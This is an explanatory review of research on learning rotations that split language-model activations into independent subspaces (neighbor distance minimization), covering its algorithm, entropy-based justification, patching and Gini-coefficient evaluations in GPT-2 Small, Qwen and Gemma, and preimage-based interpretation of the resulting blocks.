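The method searches for neighbors separately in each block, so an activation can have different neighbors in different blocks. For the activation at "a" in "under a different licence", the nearest neighbor in a block for the current token might be an "a" from a recipe. In a block for the previous token, it might be "the" in "under the bridge". If one block mixed both kinds of information, a close neighbor would have to match in both respects, which would make it harder to find.

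The orthogonality constraint prevents trivial solutions. Without it, *R* could reduce the distances between neighbors by shrinking every vector towards zero, or by copying one direction with little variation into all the blocks. An orthogonal *R* preserves the length of every vector, and its blocks together cover every direction of the space.

### A right and a wrong split in three dimensions

Huang and Hahn illustrate the idea with a three-dimensional space. As a numerical example, suppose one group has three features, with evenly spaced directions in the *xy*-plane: (1, 0, 0), (−½, √3/2, 0) and (−½, −√3/2, 0). A second group has two features, which point up and down the *z*-axis. Every activation is the sum of one feature from each group, with both strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1.

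The right split puts *x* and *y* in one block and *z* in the other. A wrong split puts *x* and *z* together and leaves *y* on its own. For 1,000 activations, the average distances to the nearest neighbor are roughly as follows:

| Split | Block | Where the points lie | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | *xy* | On three line segments of length 1 | 0.0015 |
| Right | *z* | On a line segment of length 2 | 0.0010 |
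| Wrong | *xz* | All over a rectangle | 0.0258 |
| Wrong | *y* | On a line segment, a third of them exactly at 0 | 0.0009 |

The distances add up to 0.0025 for the right split and 0.0267 for the wrong one. The wrong split has a slightly smaller distance in its one-dimensional block but a much larger one in the other, because combining *x* with *z* mixes the two groups and spreads the points over an area. More data widens the relative gap, since 100 times as many points reduce the typical distance by a factor of 100 along a line but only by a factor of 10 in a plane.

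### The algorithm

The loss compares rotations for a given list of block sizes, but the right sizes are not known in advance. NDM therefore starts with many small blocks and merges those that remain dependent. For GPT-2 Small, using the longer of the two training schedules that Huang and Hahn tried, it works like this:

1. Set *R* to the identity matrix and cut the 768 coordinates into 24 blocks of 32.
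2. Take a batch of 128 activations and a search set of up to 409,600 others, and rotate them all by *R*.
3. For each activation in the batch and each block, find the nearest activation in the search set, using only the coordinates of that block.
4. Hold these neighbors fixed, compute how the average distance changes with *R*, and update *R* by gradient descent. A special parameterization of the matrix keeps it orthogonal.
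5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. After the first 20,000 steps, pause every 8,000 steps to estimate the mutual information between each pair of blocks, and divide it by the pair's total number of dimensions.
6. If any pairs score above a threshold, merge the highest-scoring ones and go back to step 2. A block can take part in only one merger per round, and the number of mergers is at most an eighth of the number of blocks. If no pair scores above the threshold, stop.

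A merger may reorder the rows of *R* but doesn't otherwise change it. It affects the later search because a neighbor now has to be close in both former blocks at once. Training one partition on a single H100 GPU takes about two hours for one layer of GPT-2 Small, and about eight hours for models with 1.5 to 2 billion parameters.

### Recovering the groups

The tiny networks are a good test because their feature directions are known. If NDM works, each block's rows of *RW* should be nonzero only in the columns of one feature group.

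For the network with two groups of 20 features, Huang and Hahn started with six two-dimensional blocks. Before any merging, each block came to depend on only one group. The merging step then combined them into two six-dimensional blocks, one for each group. Each group occupied only five dimensions, so some directions in these blocks were unused.

Merging worked in the network with four groups in 12 dimensions because a wide range of thresholds would have given the correct answer. Two pairs of blocks each held parts of a single group, and their mutual information divided by their dimensions was 0.55 and 0.49. For every other pair, it was below 0.03. With 160 features in 32 dimensions or 400 in 64, the final partitions were nearly correct.

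The errors came mostly from the rotation. Training often got stuck with a block that mixed two groups, and neither more steps nor different optimizer settings helped. The problem showed up as a higher loss. In the four-group network, the average distance was 0.016 while one block was still mixed and 0.004 once each block held a single group.

To escape these local minima, Huang and Hahn periodically scrambled two blocks:

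1. Choose the block with the largest loss.
2. Choose a second block at random, favoring those that have a large loss themselves and share much information with the first.
3. Multiply the rows of both blocks by a random orthogonal matrix, which mixes the two blocks but leaves the others alone, and continue training.

This helped in the small networks, but less as the number of features and dimensions grew. It didn't help in preliminary tests on language models, so the main experiments don't use it. Huang and Hahn don't know why searching for neighbors among only four activations was crucial in the tiny networks. In GPT-2 Small, larger search sets generally gave better results.

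In a language model, nobody knows what loss the correct partition would have, so it is hard to tell whether training has got stuck. A side experiment by Huang and Hahn suggests that a learned partition may depend partly on the raw coordinates from which training began. When they divided a space into two blocks, making the first block a quarter of the space gave quite different results from making it three quarters. The two problems are equivalent apart from the order of the coordinates, so a perfect optimizer would have found the same solution.

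### From distances to total correlation

The hypothesis about feature groups may be only roughly true of real networks, so Huang and Hahn offer a second justification. Because a rotation leaves the entropy of the whole activation unchanged, lowering the blocks' entropies lowers their total correlation. Faivishevsky and Goldberger use the same fact for ICA in *ICA based on a Smooth Estimation of the Differential Entropy*.

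The remaining step is to connect entropy with distance. Suppose *N* activations have a probability density *f* in a block of *d* dimensions, and the nearest neighbor of one of them is at distance ε. A ball of that radius should contain roughly 1/*N* of the total probability. Its volume is *c*ε^*d*, where *c* depends only on *d*, so

*f* · *c*ε^*d* ≈ 1/*N*, and therefore −log *f* ≈ *d* log ε + log(*cN*).

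Entropy is the average of −log *f*, which gives

*H* ≈ *d* × (average of log ε) + constant.

With a more exact constant, this is the standard estimator that Kozachenko and Leonenko published in 1987. Minimizing the estimated total correlation would therefore mean minimizing the sum of *d*ₛ × (average of log εₛ) over the blocks. NDM minimizes the sum of the averages of εₛ, without the logarithm or the number of dimensions. Huang and Hahn call the connection heuristic, and their statement of the estimator also leaves out the factor *d*.

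This difference can change which partition wins. Take four independent Gaussian coordinates with standard deviations 1, 1, 9 and 9, and split them into two planes. The total correlation is zero however we pair them. With many samples, the nearest-neighbor distance in a plane is proportional to the geometric mean of the two standard deviations:

| Pairing | Relative distances | NDM's loss | Sum with logarithm and dimensions |
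|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (9, 9) | 1 and 9 | 10 | 2 log 1 + 2 log 9 = 4 log 3 |
| (1, 9) and (1, 9) | 3 and 3 | 6 | 2 log 3 + 2 log 3 = 4 log 3 |

NDM clearly favors the second pairing, although the blocks are equally independent in both. In real activations, this kind of bias could outweigh a small dependence between blocks. Whitening the activations first would remove the bias in this example but, as in ICA, the subspaces would usually no longer be perpendicular.

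Plain distances do have a sound connection with entropy inside a single block. Pál, Póczos and Szepesvári (2010), in *Estimation of Rényi Entropy and Mutual Information Based on Generalized Nearest-Neighbor Graphs*, study Rényi entropy, a family of measures with a parameter α that includes ordinary entropy at α = 1. They prove that, for a density with bounded support, the sum of nearest-neighbor distances gives a consistent estimate of the Rényi entropy with α = 1 − 1/*d*. For a block of 32 dimensions, α is about 0.97, so a shorter average distance within the block indicates a lower entropy of nearly the ordinary kind. But their estimator also takes the logarithm of the summed distances and multiplies it by *d*. NDM's loss uses the plain distances, so its weakness is in how it weighs blocks against one another.

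Huang and Hahn tried adding the logarithm and found that it didn't help, possibly because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. According to *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024), duplicate points make the estimated entropy infinitely negative, which is the correct value for a distribution that puts positive probability on a single point. In the three-dimensional example, a third of the activations have *y* = 0, so a loss with the logarithm would be minus infinity, the best possible value, for the wrong split. The tiny networks have the same problem, because a silent group adds exactly zero to the activation.

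The derivation also assumes that a density exists and is nearly constant within each ball. Perfect feature groups violate the first assumption, because their points lie on lines and fill no volume. Real activations are noisier, but even several hundred thousand of them are sparse in a block of 32 or more dimensions, so nearest neighbors can be far apart. The derivation is therefore a reason to try the loss, but it can't guarantee that a lower loss means less dependence. In practice, the estimated mutual information between blocks fell during training on language models.

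### Choosing the block sizes

Minimizing the loss can't determine the block sizes, because distances in blocks of different sizes aren't comparable. Minimizing total correlation can't either, because merging blocks never raises it. NDM therefore uses a threshold on mutual information to determine when to stop merging.

The mutual information estimates come from a nearest-neighbor method that Kraskov and colleagues introduced in *Estimating Mutual Information*. Larger blocks have more information to share, so Huang and Hahn divide the estimates by the number of dimensions, which they describe as a very rough stand-in for a block's entropy. The estimates are rough too. The convergence rate in *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) implies that their error shrinks very slowly with more data when the blocks are large.

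The threshold strongly affects the result. The table shows how many blocks Huang and Hahn obtained at four layers of GPT-2 Small with their largest search set:

| Threshold | Merging every 4,000 steps | Merging every 8,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5, 6, 5, 6 | 9, 9, 9, 9 |
| 0.03 | 7, 9, 8, 10 | 9, 9, 9, 10 |
| 0.04 | 10, 10, 12, 13 | 11, 11, 12, 13 |
| 0.05 | 10, 13, 15, 16 | 12, 15, 14, 15 |

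The repeated nines probably reflect a limit on training time. Huang and Hahn stopped all runs after 100,000 steps, which allows ten rounds of merging on the slower schedule. At most an eighth of the blocks can merge per round, so ten rounds can reduce 24 blocks to no fewer than nine. On the faster schedule, the same threshold of 0.02 left only five or six blocks. Some of the nine-block partitions may therefore still have contained pairs of blocks that exceeded the threshold.

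In the tiny networks, dependent and independent pairs were far apart, so the exact threshold hardly mattered. GPT-2 Small has no such gap, as the steady change in the number of blocks shows. Huang and Hahn chose 0.04 with the slower schedule because it gave the best results in patching tests based on known mechanisms of the model. Training the rotation requires no labels, but they used knowledge of what the model computes to choose these settings, and the final block sizes depend on that choice.

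NDM also cannot find a subspace smaller than its starting blocks, which had 32 dimensions in GPT-2 Small (half the width of an attention head), 64 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 72 in Gemma-2-2B. Huang and Hahn acknowledge that a variable with only a few values, such as sentiment, probably needs far fewer dimensions. It would then share a block with other information, however well the rotation fits.

### Alternatives to merging and to nearest neighbors

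NDM's merging resembles the older method of running ICA and then grouping the components that remain dependent. *Independent Subspace Analysis can Cope with the ‘Curse of Dimensionality’* (Szabó and Lőrincz, 2007) used that method to avoid both fixing a list of block sizes and searching through every possible list.

Huang and Hahn also tried splitting blocks instead of merging them. They divided the space into two blocks at several size ratios, trained a rotation for each ratio, and kept the one with the lowest mutual information between the blocks. They then split each block in the same way, producing a tree in which a block for the current token could branch into the token itself and facts the model has retrieved about it. But each split requires training several rotations, and in preliminary tests the results were no better than with merging.

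Two other alternatives replaced nearest neighbors with neural networks trained against the rotation. In the first, a network learned to tell whether the contents of two blocks came from the same activation, which is possible only if the blocks share information. The rotation learned to make this as hard as possible. This method barely reduced the mutual information between the blocks, as measured by the nearest-neighbor estimator. In the second, two networks learned to predict each block from the other, while the rotation learned to make their predictions fail. This worked better, but it was harder to train than the splitting method and left much more mutual information between the blocks. Huang and Hahn suspect that both methods may have failed because training networks against the rotation is hard to optimize, so the failures don't rule out the objectives themselves.

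The averaging used in Faivishevsky and Goldberger's ICA method might make NDM's optimization smoother. NDM's gradient depends only on each point's current nearest neighbor, which can change suddenly as the space rotates. Faivishevsky and Goldberger averaged the entropy estimates based on the first, second, third and all further neighbors, which yields a smooth function of the distances between all pairs of points. Their method recovered mixed signals more accurately than the competing methods in most of their tests, but these tests involved at most four one-dimensional sources.

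## Does a learned partition separate information better than a fixed one?

Huang and Hahn tested whether NDM's blocks match anything the model uses, since the distances that NDM minimizes can't show this. They patched the blocks in GPT-2 Small and compared them with those of several other partitions, using two tasks for which earlier researchers had worked out what information the model holds at which layer and token. With a good partition, patching one block should change the output, and patching any other block should barely affect it.

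### Five tests from two known circuits

A circuit is a set of model components that carry out a task together. In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced the circuit for indirect-object identification, where the model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". Counting layers from 0, it works roughly like this:

1. By the end of layer 4, attention heads have copied the name "John" to the token after it, "went".
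2. By the end of layer 6, induction heads at the second "John" have used this copy to find the first one. They record whether the first "John" came before or after "Mary".
3. By the end of layer 8, other heads have copied this position and the name "John" to the last token, "to".
4. Later heads use both to avoid "John" and copy "Mary".

The second circuit, which Hanna and colleagues traced in 2023, handles a greater-than task. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should favor numbers above 32. By the end of layer 9, attention heads have copied "32" to the last token, where MLPs raise the probability of later years.

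Huang and Hahn built five tests on these circuits, each of which changes one piece of information:

| Test | After layer | Token | Information that changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | The ones after the first two names | Which name came just before |
| 2 | 6 | The second "John" | Whether the first "John" came before or after "Mary" |
| 3 | 8 | The last | Same as in test 2 |
| 4 | 8 | The last | Which name occurs twice |
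| 5 | 9 | The last | The last two digits of the starting year |

For tests 1 to 3, the altered prompt swaps the first two names. For test 4, it swaps the names throughout, so that Mary gives the drink. For test 5, it replaces the two digits with 01. The choice of layer matters in test 1 because a head in layer 4 could write the original name back if the patch were one layer earlier, and some induction heads would already have read that name if the patch were one layer later.

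They patched one block at a time from the altered run into the original run and averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts. In the first four tests, the effect is the drop in the score difference (correct name minus repeated name). In the fifth, it is the drop in the total probability of all valid years.

### Measuring concentration with the Gini coefficient

Economists use the Gini coefficient to measure how unequal incomes are. Huang and Hahn use it to measure how unequal the patching effects of the blocks are. If a partition has *S* blocks and patching block *s* has the effect Δₛ, then

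*G* = (sum of |Δᵢ − Δⱼ| over all ordered pairs of blocks) / (2*S* × sum of all Δₛ).

*G* is 0 if all *S* blocks have the same effect. If only one block has any effect, *G* is (*S* − 1)/*S*, which is 0.92 for 13 blocks.

NDM's partition for test 5 has 13 blocks. Patching one of them lowers the probability of valid years by 29.7 percentage points, and patching another lowers it by 5.4. The other eleven effects are 1.9, 1.8, 1.2, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, so all 13 add up to 45.0. The differences are:

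- 341.1 in total between the largest effect and the other twelve
- 49.5 between the second largest and the remaining eleven
- 30.0 among those eleven

These add up to 420.6. The formula counts each pair twice, so *G* = 841.2/(2 × 13 × 45.0) = 0.72. After inspecting several such distributions, Huang and Hahn concluded that a good partition should score above 0.6.

A partition with one huge block and many tiny ones could also get a high score, because the huge block would contain almost any information. A second version of *G* corrects for this by first dividing each effect by the block's number of dimensions. On test 5, a partition learned by splitting blocks instead of merging them had a plain score of 0.78, better than NDM's 0.72, but its dominant block had 162 dimensions and NDM's had only 64. After dividing by size, it scored 0.55 and NDM scored 0.67.

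Unequal block sizes also raise the plain score, even when information isn't concentrated in any block. For example, NDM's blocks at layer 4 have between 32 and 128 dimensions, so *G* would still be 0.28 if every effect were exactly proportional to block size.

Dividing by size doesn't account for differences in variance. PCA can pack most of the variance into a few small blocks, and patching such a block may change the activation a lot whatever information is being tested. The block would then have a large effect per dimension in every test. In the third version of *G*, Huang and Hahn therefore divide each effect by the block's total variance. But high variance doesn't always mean a large effect. In test 2, one 32-dimensional PCA block had 78% of the variance but only 4% of the summed effects of all blocks.

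None of the three versions depends on the overall size of the effects, since doubling every effect leaves *G* unchanged. In test 1, the sizes also favor NDM. Patching its dominant block reduced the gap between the two names' scores by 3.60, and no other block reduced it by more than 0.03. The effects of all eleven coordinate blocks added up to only 2.04.

### Results in GPT-2 Small

Huang and Hahn compared NDM with five other partitions. Four of them have the same block sizes as NDM's partition. Two of these four are fixed: one splits the raw coordinates into blocks, and the other splits the coordinates after a random rotation. The other two use PCA and give the directions with the most variance either to the smallest blocks or to the largest.

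The fifth partition comes from the features of a sparse autoencoder. Huang and Hahn grouped features with similar directions into clusters, then reconstructed the activations using one cluster's features at a time. From each reconstruction, they took the main directions that earlier blocks didn't already cover and made them a new block. This partition has its own block sizes.

The table shows the average of each version of *G* over the five tests. The last column is the average of the other three.

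| Partition | Plain | Divided by dimensions | Divided by variance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate blocks | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Random rotation | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| PCA, most variance in the largest blocks | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| PCA, most variance in the smallest blocks | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Clustered SAE features | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
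| NDM | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Coordinate blocks do no better than a random rotation, which fits the earlier evidence that the residual stream's coordinates are largely arbitrary. Their plain score comes mostly from the unequal block sizes. Dividing by size lowers it to 0.09, so each block's effect is roughly proportional to its share of the dimensions.

All four partitions fitted to activations beat both fixed ones, but PCA does so by much less than the other two. The criterion for choosing a rotation therefore matters a lot, and fitting it to the data isn't enough by itself.

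NDM's lead over the clustered SAE features depends on the two corrections, because their plain scores are almost the same overall. The clustered features have the higher plain score in test 3 (0.73 against 0.63) and test 4 (0.74 against 0.50). After dividing by size, NDM scores higher in both tests (0.70 against 0.39 and 0.55 against 0.31). The clustered partition has seven to nine blocks per layer, while NDM's has 11 to 13, so larger blocks probably explain part of the clustered features' high plain scores.

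Test 3 remains mixed, because the clustered features lead again when we divide by variance (0.54 against 0.38). This correction may understate NDM's performance. NDM's dominant block had an effect of 2.31, compared with 0.78 for the next block. But activations in the dominant block have extremely large norms at end-of-text tokens, which inflates its variance even though the test prompts don't depend on those tokens.

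The Gini coefficient also can't show whether different kinds of information end up in different blocks. A partition could score well on tests 3 and 4, which use the same layer and token, even if the same block dominated both.

### How fair was the comparison?

Huang and Hahn tried 24 combinations of search-set size, merging schedule and merging threshold for NDM, and the comparison uses the one that scored best on these same five tests. The overall scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.71, with a median of 0.63. A stricter procedure would have chosen the settings on some tests and reported the score on others.

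The clustered features were also tuned on the same tests. Thirteen configurations gave usable partitions, with scores from 0.31 to 0.56 and a median of 0.47. NDM is therefore ahead on both best score and median. Its worst setting beats PCA, but two of its 24 settings do worse than the best clustered partition.

Slower merging, which also means longer training, usually raised NDM's score. With the slower schedule and the largest search set, all four thresholds scored between 0.65 and 0.71, so the choice of threshold changed the score by at most 0.06. But Huang and Hahn give only one score for each setting, so it is hard to judge how much the scores would change if training were repeated.

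The block sizes may also bias the comparison. Larger blocks make a high plain score easier to get, so giving the baselines NDM's sizes keeps size differences from affecting the comparison of rotations. But NDM fits those sizes to its own rotation, and PCA might do better with others. Sizes matter less for the coordinate blocks and the random rotation, whose effects are already nearly proportional to size.

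The scores also depend on the training text. Huang and Hahn collected activations on MiniPile, a text dataset. When they switched to OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's training data, scores fell by 0.04 to 0.11 in all six settings they tried. The two best settings, both at 0.71, fell to 0.61 and 0.60, only slightly above the clustered features' 0.56. The loss came entirely from tests 2 to 5. Huang and Hahn suspect that MiniPile helps because it is more diverse. Replacing Euclidean distance with cosine similarity had less effect, changing scores by between -0.06 and +0.01.

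Coordinate blocks and a random rotation are also weak choices of fixed partition. The weights fix the output subspace of each attention head, and some of these subspaces have a known function. An obvious baseline for test 1 would be the 64-dimensional output subspace of a head that copies the previous token. Unlike NDM, this baseline requires knowing the circuit in order to pick the right head. But a comparison with only coordinate blocks and a random rotation can't show that NDM's block isolates the information better than that head's subspace does.

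Four of the five tests come from a single circuit, and all five use sentences built from templates. Patching can also mislead. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) shows that patching part of an activation can have a larger effect than patching all of it. Huang and Hahn argue that NDM doesn't search for large patching effects, and that the known patching illusions involve parts that share much more information than NDM's blocks do. This is a reasonable defense of the rotation, but they used patching scores to choose the settings.

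### Mutual information and competing sources of knowledge

Huang and Hahn also estimated the mutual information between every pair of blocks. At all four GPT-2 layers they tested, NDM's blocks shared less information than coordinate blocks of the same sizes. NDM is designed to produce this result, but the comparison isn't an independent check because NDM uses the same estimator to choose which blocks to merge.

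Huang and Hahn then applied NDM to Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. Nobody had traced comparably detailed circuits in these models, so they designed prompts that contradict what the model learned in training. One prompt states that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, gives a true example about another laureate, and then asks for Planck's field. The model can copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics" from training.

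To test whether different blocks support the two answers, they altered the prompt in two ways:

- Replacing both mentions of Planck with an invented name leaves the model nothing to recall, but it can still copy "Literature".
- Replacing only the first mention breaks the link between Planck and "Literature", but the model can still recall "Physics".

They patched one block at a time from each altered prompt into the original run, at every token. They used 552 laureates for Qwen and 719 for Gemma, keeping only those whose field the model knew and could express as a single token.

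Without patching, Qwen copied the answer from the prompt about 60% of the time. When Huang and Hahn patched the whole 1,536-dimensional activation from the first kind of altered prompt, Qwen always copied. Patching a single 256-dimensional NDM block had the same effect. Patching that block from the second kind of altered prompt didn't change how often the model recalled the true field, so the block matters for recall but apparently not for copying. A 64-dimensional block showed the opposite pattern. Gemma also had some blocks that strongly affected only one of copying and recall.

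In the coordinate, random and PCA partitions, by contrast, blocks with a large effect on one source tended to have a large effect on the other. This difference is better evidence of separation than a high Gini coefficient, because it comes from comparing two kinds of information in the same activation.

The Qwen result also suggests that low mutual information between blocks isn't enough to separate mechanisms. Huang and Hahn noticed that many of Qwen's coordinate blocks were already quite independent, yet patching them didn't separate recall from copying. Two blocks can share little information even if each contains some of what both mechanisms use.

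Huang and Hahn don't claim that the blocks store the two kinds of knowledge. A block might instead hold something that helps the model retrieve an answer, such as the person's name or the fact that the name occurred earlier. They also note that a correct partition could have blocks that both mechanisms use. The two mechanisms need not occupy separate blocks at every layer, and Huang and Hahn chose one middle layer in each model after preliminary patching experiments.

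The evidence is also narrower than in the GPT-2 tests, since it covers only Nobel laureates. The researchers again chose the best of several settings for each model. The comparison with the baselines relies on plots of individual blocks, without a summary score like the Gini coefficient.

They chose these prompts partly because NDM isn't suited to separating closely related facts. A city's country and continent, for example, share so much information that NDM might merge the blocks that contain them. A researcher who wants to change a city's country without changing its continent would need a different criterion for learning the split.

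### Later tests with other methods

No other group appears to have repeated the GPT-2 comparison, but later studies test related claims. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) studies how a model uses examples in its prompt to work out a relation between words. Accuracy was 40.0% without examples and 66.0% with them. The researchers patched residual-stream activations from the run with examples into the other run:

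| Part patched | Dimensions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 40.0% |
| Learned subspace | 73 | 60.5% |
| Everything except that subspace | 4,023 | 40.0% |
| Whole activation | 4,096 | 65.5% |

A learned subspace with under 2% of the dimensions therefore accounts for most of the improvement. Changing the other dimensions alone has no effect, but changing them as well as the subspace adds five points, so the two parts don't act entirely separately. The experiment covers only one subspace and its complement, and doesn't test whether a full partition can separate many kinds of information.

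Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, compare fixed and learned axes more directly. They divide a representation into one subspace for each of two functions and a third for everything else. They do this with three kinds of map:

- A reordering assigns each existing coordinate to one of the three parts.
- A rotation allows any perpendicular axes.
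- A general invertible map also allows axes that aren't perpendicular.

The reordering makes the coordinate baseline stronger than Huang and Hahn's, which always used runs of consecutive coordinates, because reordering could bring the relevant coordinates together if they were merely scattered.

For language models, Saha and colleagues tried to separate syntax from meaning in the average activation over a sentence's tokens. They trained the maps on sentences that shared either their meaning or their grammatical template, then tested them on new sentences. In the test for meaning, they looked for one paraphrase among 70 sentences with the same grammar but different words. Their score is the intended subspace's accuracy minus the other subspace's accuracy, divided by the intended subspace's accuracy. It is 0 if both are equally accurate and 1 if only the intended subspace ever succeeds.

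| Map | Syntax | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Rotation | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| General invertible map | 0.94 | 0.66 |

A rotation separates information much better than even a learned choice of coordinates, and allowing axes that aren't perpendicular adds little further improvement. The paper attributes these results to Pythia 410M in one place and GPT-2 XL in another, but it reports the same ranking across models with 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

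The requirement on the map matters more in an image model. When Saha and colleagues separated an image's content from its artistic style, searching the style subspace returned 1.1 times as many style matches as searching the content subspace with a reordering, 7.2 times as many with a rotation and 16.1 times as many with a general map. When they shuffled the labels before training, all three maps fell to about chance level on new images, which suggests that the freedom of the more general maps did not create the separation by itself.

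Because these experiments use labels, they show that a separating rotation exists, but not that a method like NDM would find it. Retrieval also measures only what information a subspace contains. To test what information a network uses, Saha and colleagues studied small recurrent networks trained on cognitive tasks. They set one subspace to zero while the network ran and checked whether this impaired one task but spared the other. They then set the other subspace to zero and checked for the opposite effect. Their score is near 0 unless both effects appear.

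| Network | Single units | Rotation | General invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven tasks, softplus units | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Eleven tasks, tanh units | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Judging motion or color, tanh units | About 0 | About 0 | 0.28 |

Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU, while tanh levels off in both directions. The first two rows compare them on the same pair of tasks, responding opposite to a stimulus and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. Single units already separate these tasks fairly well with softplus, but separating them with tanh requires a rotation, and searching for a better assignment of units raised the tanh score only to 0.08. A nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately therefore doesn't guarantee that splitting activations by unit will separate information well.

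Part of the advantage of the more flexible maps in the first two rows may come from how they were trained. Saha and colleagues started the rotation from the unit-based split and the general map from the learned rotation, kept whichever version did best during training, and then tested it on new trials.

In the motion and color network, a rotation, which keeps the subspaces perpendicular, didn't help at any subspace size tested, from 2 to 50 of the 256 dimensions. A more general map can produce subspaces that aren't perpendicular. With such a map and 15 dimensions per subspace, removing the motion subspace cut accuracy on motion by about 39% and barely affected color. Random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts scored about 0.001, so the result depends on the particular directions and not only on the freedom to stretch.

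## How can one tell that a direction or subspace has a meaning?

A patching test shows that a block matters for the information a researcher chose to change. It doesn't show what else the block contains, or what it contains in ordinary text. Researchers who say that a direction or subspace has a meaning usually rely on one of three tests:

- **Description:** a person or a language model looks at inputs that give the part similar or high values, and can say what they have in common.
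- **Prediction:** someone who knows only the description can tell how the part will respond to new inputs.
- **Intervention:** changing the part changes the model's output in the way the description implies.

A part can pass only some of these tests. For example, most of Liu and Han's ICA components passed the first two, but the study didn't test whether the model uses them.

### Finding inputs with the same activation

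One can interpret a single direction by looking at the texts that have the highest values along it. This doesn't work for a subspace of 64 dimensions, because it has no single value to rank texts by. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, instead look for inputs that produce nearly the same activation. If an activation encodes only that the subject is John, "John is on leave today" and "John has a cute dog" will produce the same vector, and a sentence about Mary will not. The information in the activation is whatever the inputs that produce it have in common.

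Let *f*(*x*) be the activation that input *x* produces at a chosen place in the network, and let *z* be the activation to explain. Its preimage is the set of all inputs *x* with

*D*(*f*(*x*), *z*) ≤ ε,

where *D* is a measure of distance and ε is a threshold. The threshold is necessary because different inputs rarely produce exactly the same vector. Huang and colleagues varied ε until the inputs shared a coherent concept, which makes a readable result more likely.

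There are too many possible inputs to check them all, so a second transformer is trained to generate inputs from an activation. Each generated input is run through the original model, and only those within the threshold are kept. Every kept input therefore belongs to the preimage, but the generator could miss whole kinds of input, which would make the activation look more specific than it is.

One of their test models counts characters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it should answer 8. After the first layer, the preimage at the final "v" contains only inputs with the same letter and the same count. In the next layer, the model copies the result to the colon. The preimage at the colon includes inputs with other target letters, as long as the count is the same, so the model has kept the number and mostly dropped the letter. Patching confirmed that the count passes from the final "v" to the colon.

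Preimages can also reveal distinctions that nobody thought to test for. In a model that adds three-digit numbers, one part of the network usually encoded the two tens digits separately, but it encoded some pairs that add up to 9 the same way. A carry from the ones place can reach the hundreds place only when the tens digits add up to 9.

### Eleven subspaces in one layer of GPT-2 Small

Huang and Hahn applied this method to the blocks of their NDM partition. They argue that preimages work better for subspaces than for the whole residual stream. To match closely in the whole stream, inputs must share the token, the position and the topic, so few qualify, and a block with large values can outweigh the others.

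They also replaced the generator with a search. They ran GPT-2 Small on 2,000 passages from MiniPile and 2,000 prompts from the two circuit tasks, and stored 1,178,970 activations for each layer they studied. For a given activation and block, they retrieved all stored activations whose projections had a cosine similarity above 0.85 with the given activation's projection.

This is how they found the four blocks that hold the token, the previous token, the position and the topic at "a" in "under a different licence", after layer 4. One token later, at "different", the same four blocks gave the token "different", the previous token "a", a position of about 119, and software development. The content changed but the kind of information stayed the same, as one would expect if each block works like a variable. Huang and Hahn described all eleven blocks of this layer:

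| Block | Dimensions | What the retrieved inputs share |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3, 5 | 128, 128, 96, 64 | The last few tokens, in slightly different ways |
| 2 | 96 | The current token |
| 4 | 64 | Repetition of the current token, or else the token itself |
| 6 | 64 | The previous token |
| 7 | 32 | The position |
| 8 | 32 | The topic |
| 9, 10 | 32, 32 | Nothing clear |

Some blocks are less consistent than the table suggests. In block 0, the search matched "for" and "a" by the token alone, but matched "while" only with other cases of "for a while". In block 4, a fairly rare token that had occurred earlier in the text matched other repeated tokens, whatever they were. A token that wasn't repeated, such as "above", matched only itself. The block may hold the token by default and overwrite it when the token is repeated. Huang and Hahn also consider the possibility that the partition failed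 to separate two variables.

In block 9, almost all activations point in a similar direction, so cosine similarity can't distinguish them. Their lengths are usually small in the middle of a word and reach about 2,000 at end-of-text tokens. Cosine similarity ignores length, so this search can't recover whatever the length encodes.

A bigger limitation is that many of the blocks overlap in meaning. Blocks 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5, which make up 512 of the 768 dimensions, all describe the current token and its immediate context. The clean examples of position, topic and previous token come from the remaining third.

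In later layers, the description and intervention tests sometimes give conflicting results. The layer 8 block that dominated the patching test for the first "John"'s position clearly affects the output, but Huang and Hahn found it hard to interpret. It has the same problem as block 9, in that nearly all its activations point the same way. In layer 9, patching identified a block that carries the starting year in the greater-than task. Its preimages showed that in ordinary text the block holds whatever token the induction heads have copied, such as the word fragment "ant". The year is just one such token, so a label based on patching alone would have been too narrow. Another four of that layer's 13 blocks had no clear interpretation.

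Huang and Hahn interpreted the preimages themselves and didn't measure how well their descriptions predict new cases. They sometimes lowered the threshold to 0.7 to get enough examples. All their examples come from NDM, with none from coordinate blocks or a random rotation for comparison. Blocks from those methods might look readable too. A random projection onto 128 dimensions roughly preserves distances, so neighbors in it would still tend to come from similar texts. But random blocks should all show a similar mixture of information, so the differences between NDM's blocks are better evidence of meaning than the readability of any one block.

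### Why the strongest examples can mislead

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues had already found random directions surprisingly readable in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They studied BERT, an older language model that represents a sentence as 768 numbers in its final layer. They called these numbers neurons, though they aren't MLP neurons. For each one, they looked at the ten sentences with the highest values.

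The top Quora questions for coordinate 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences described events on particular dates, and the top sentences from novels described people taking objects out of pockets and cases. Each set suggests a clear meaning, but the three meanings are unrelated.

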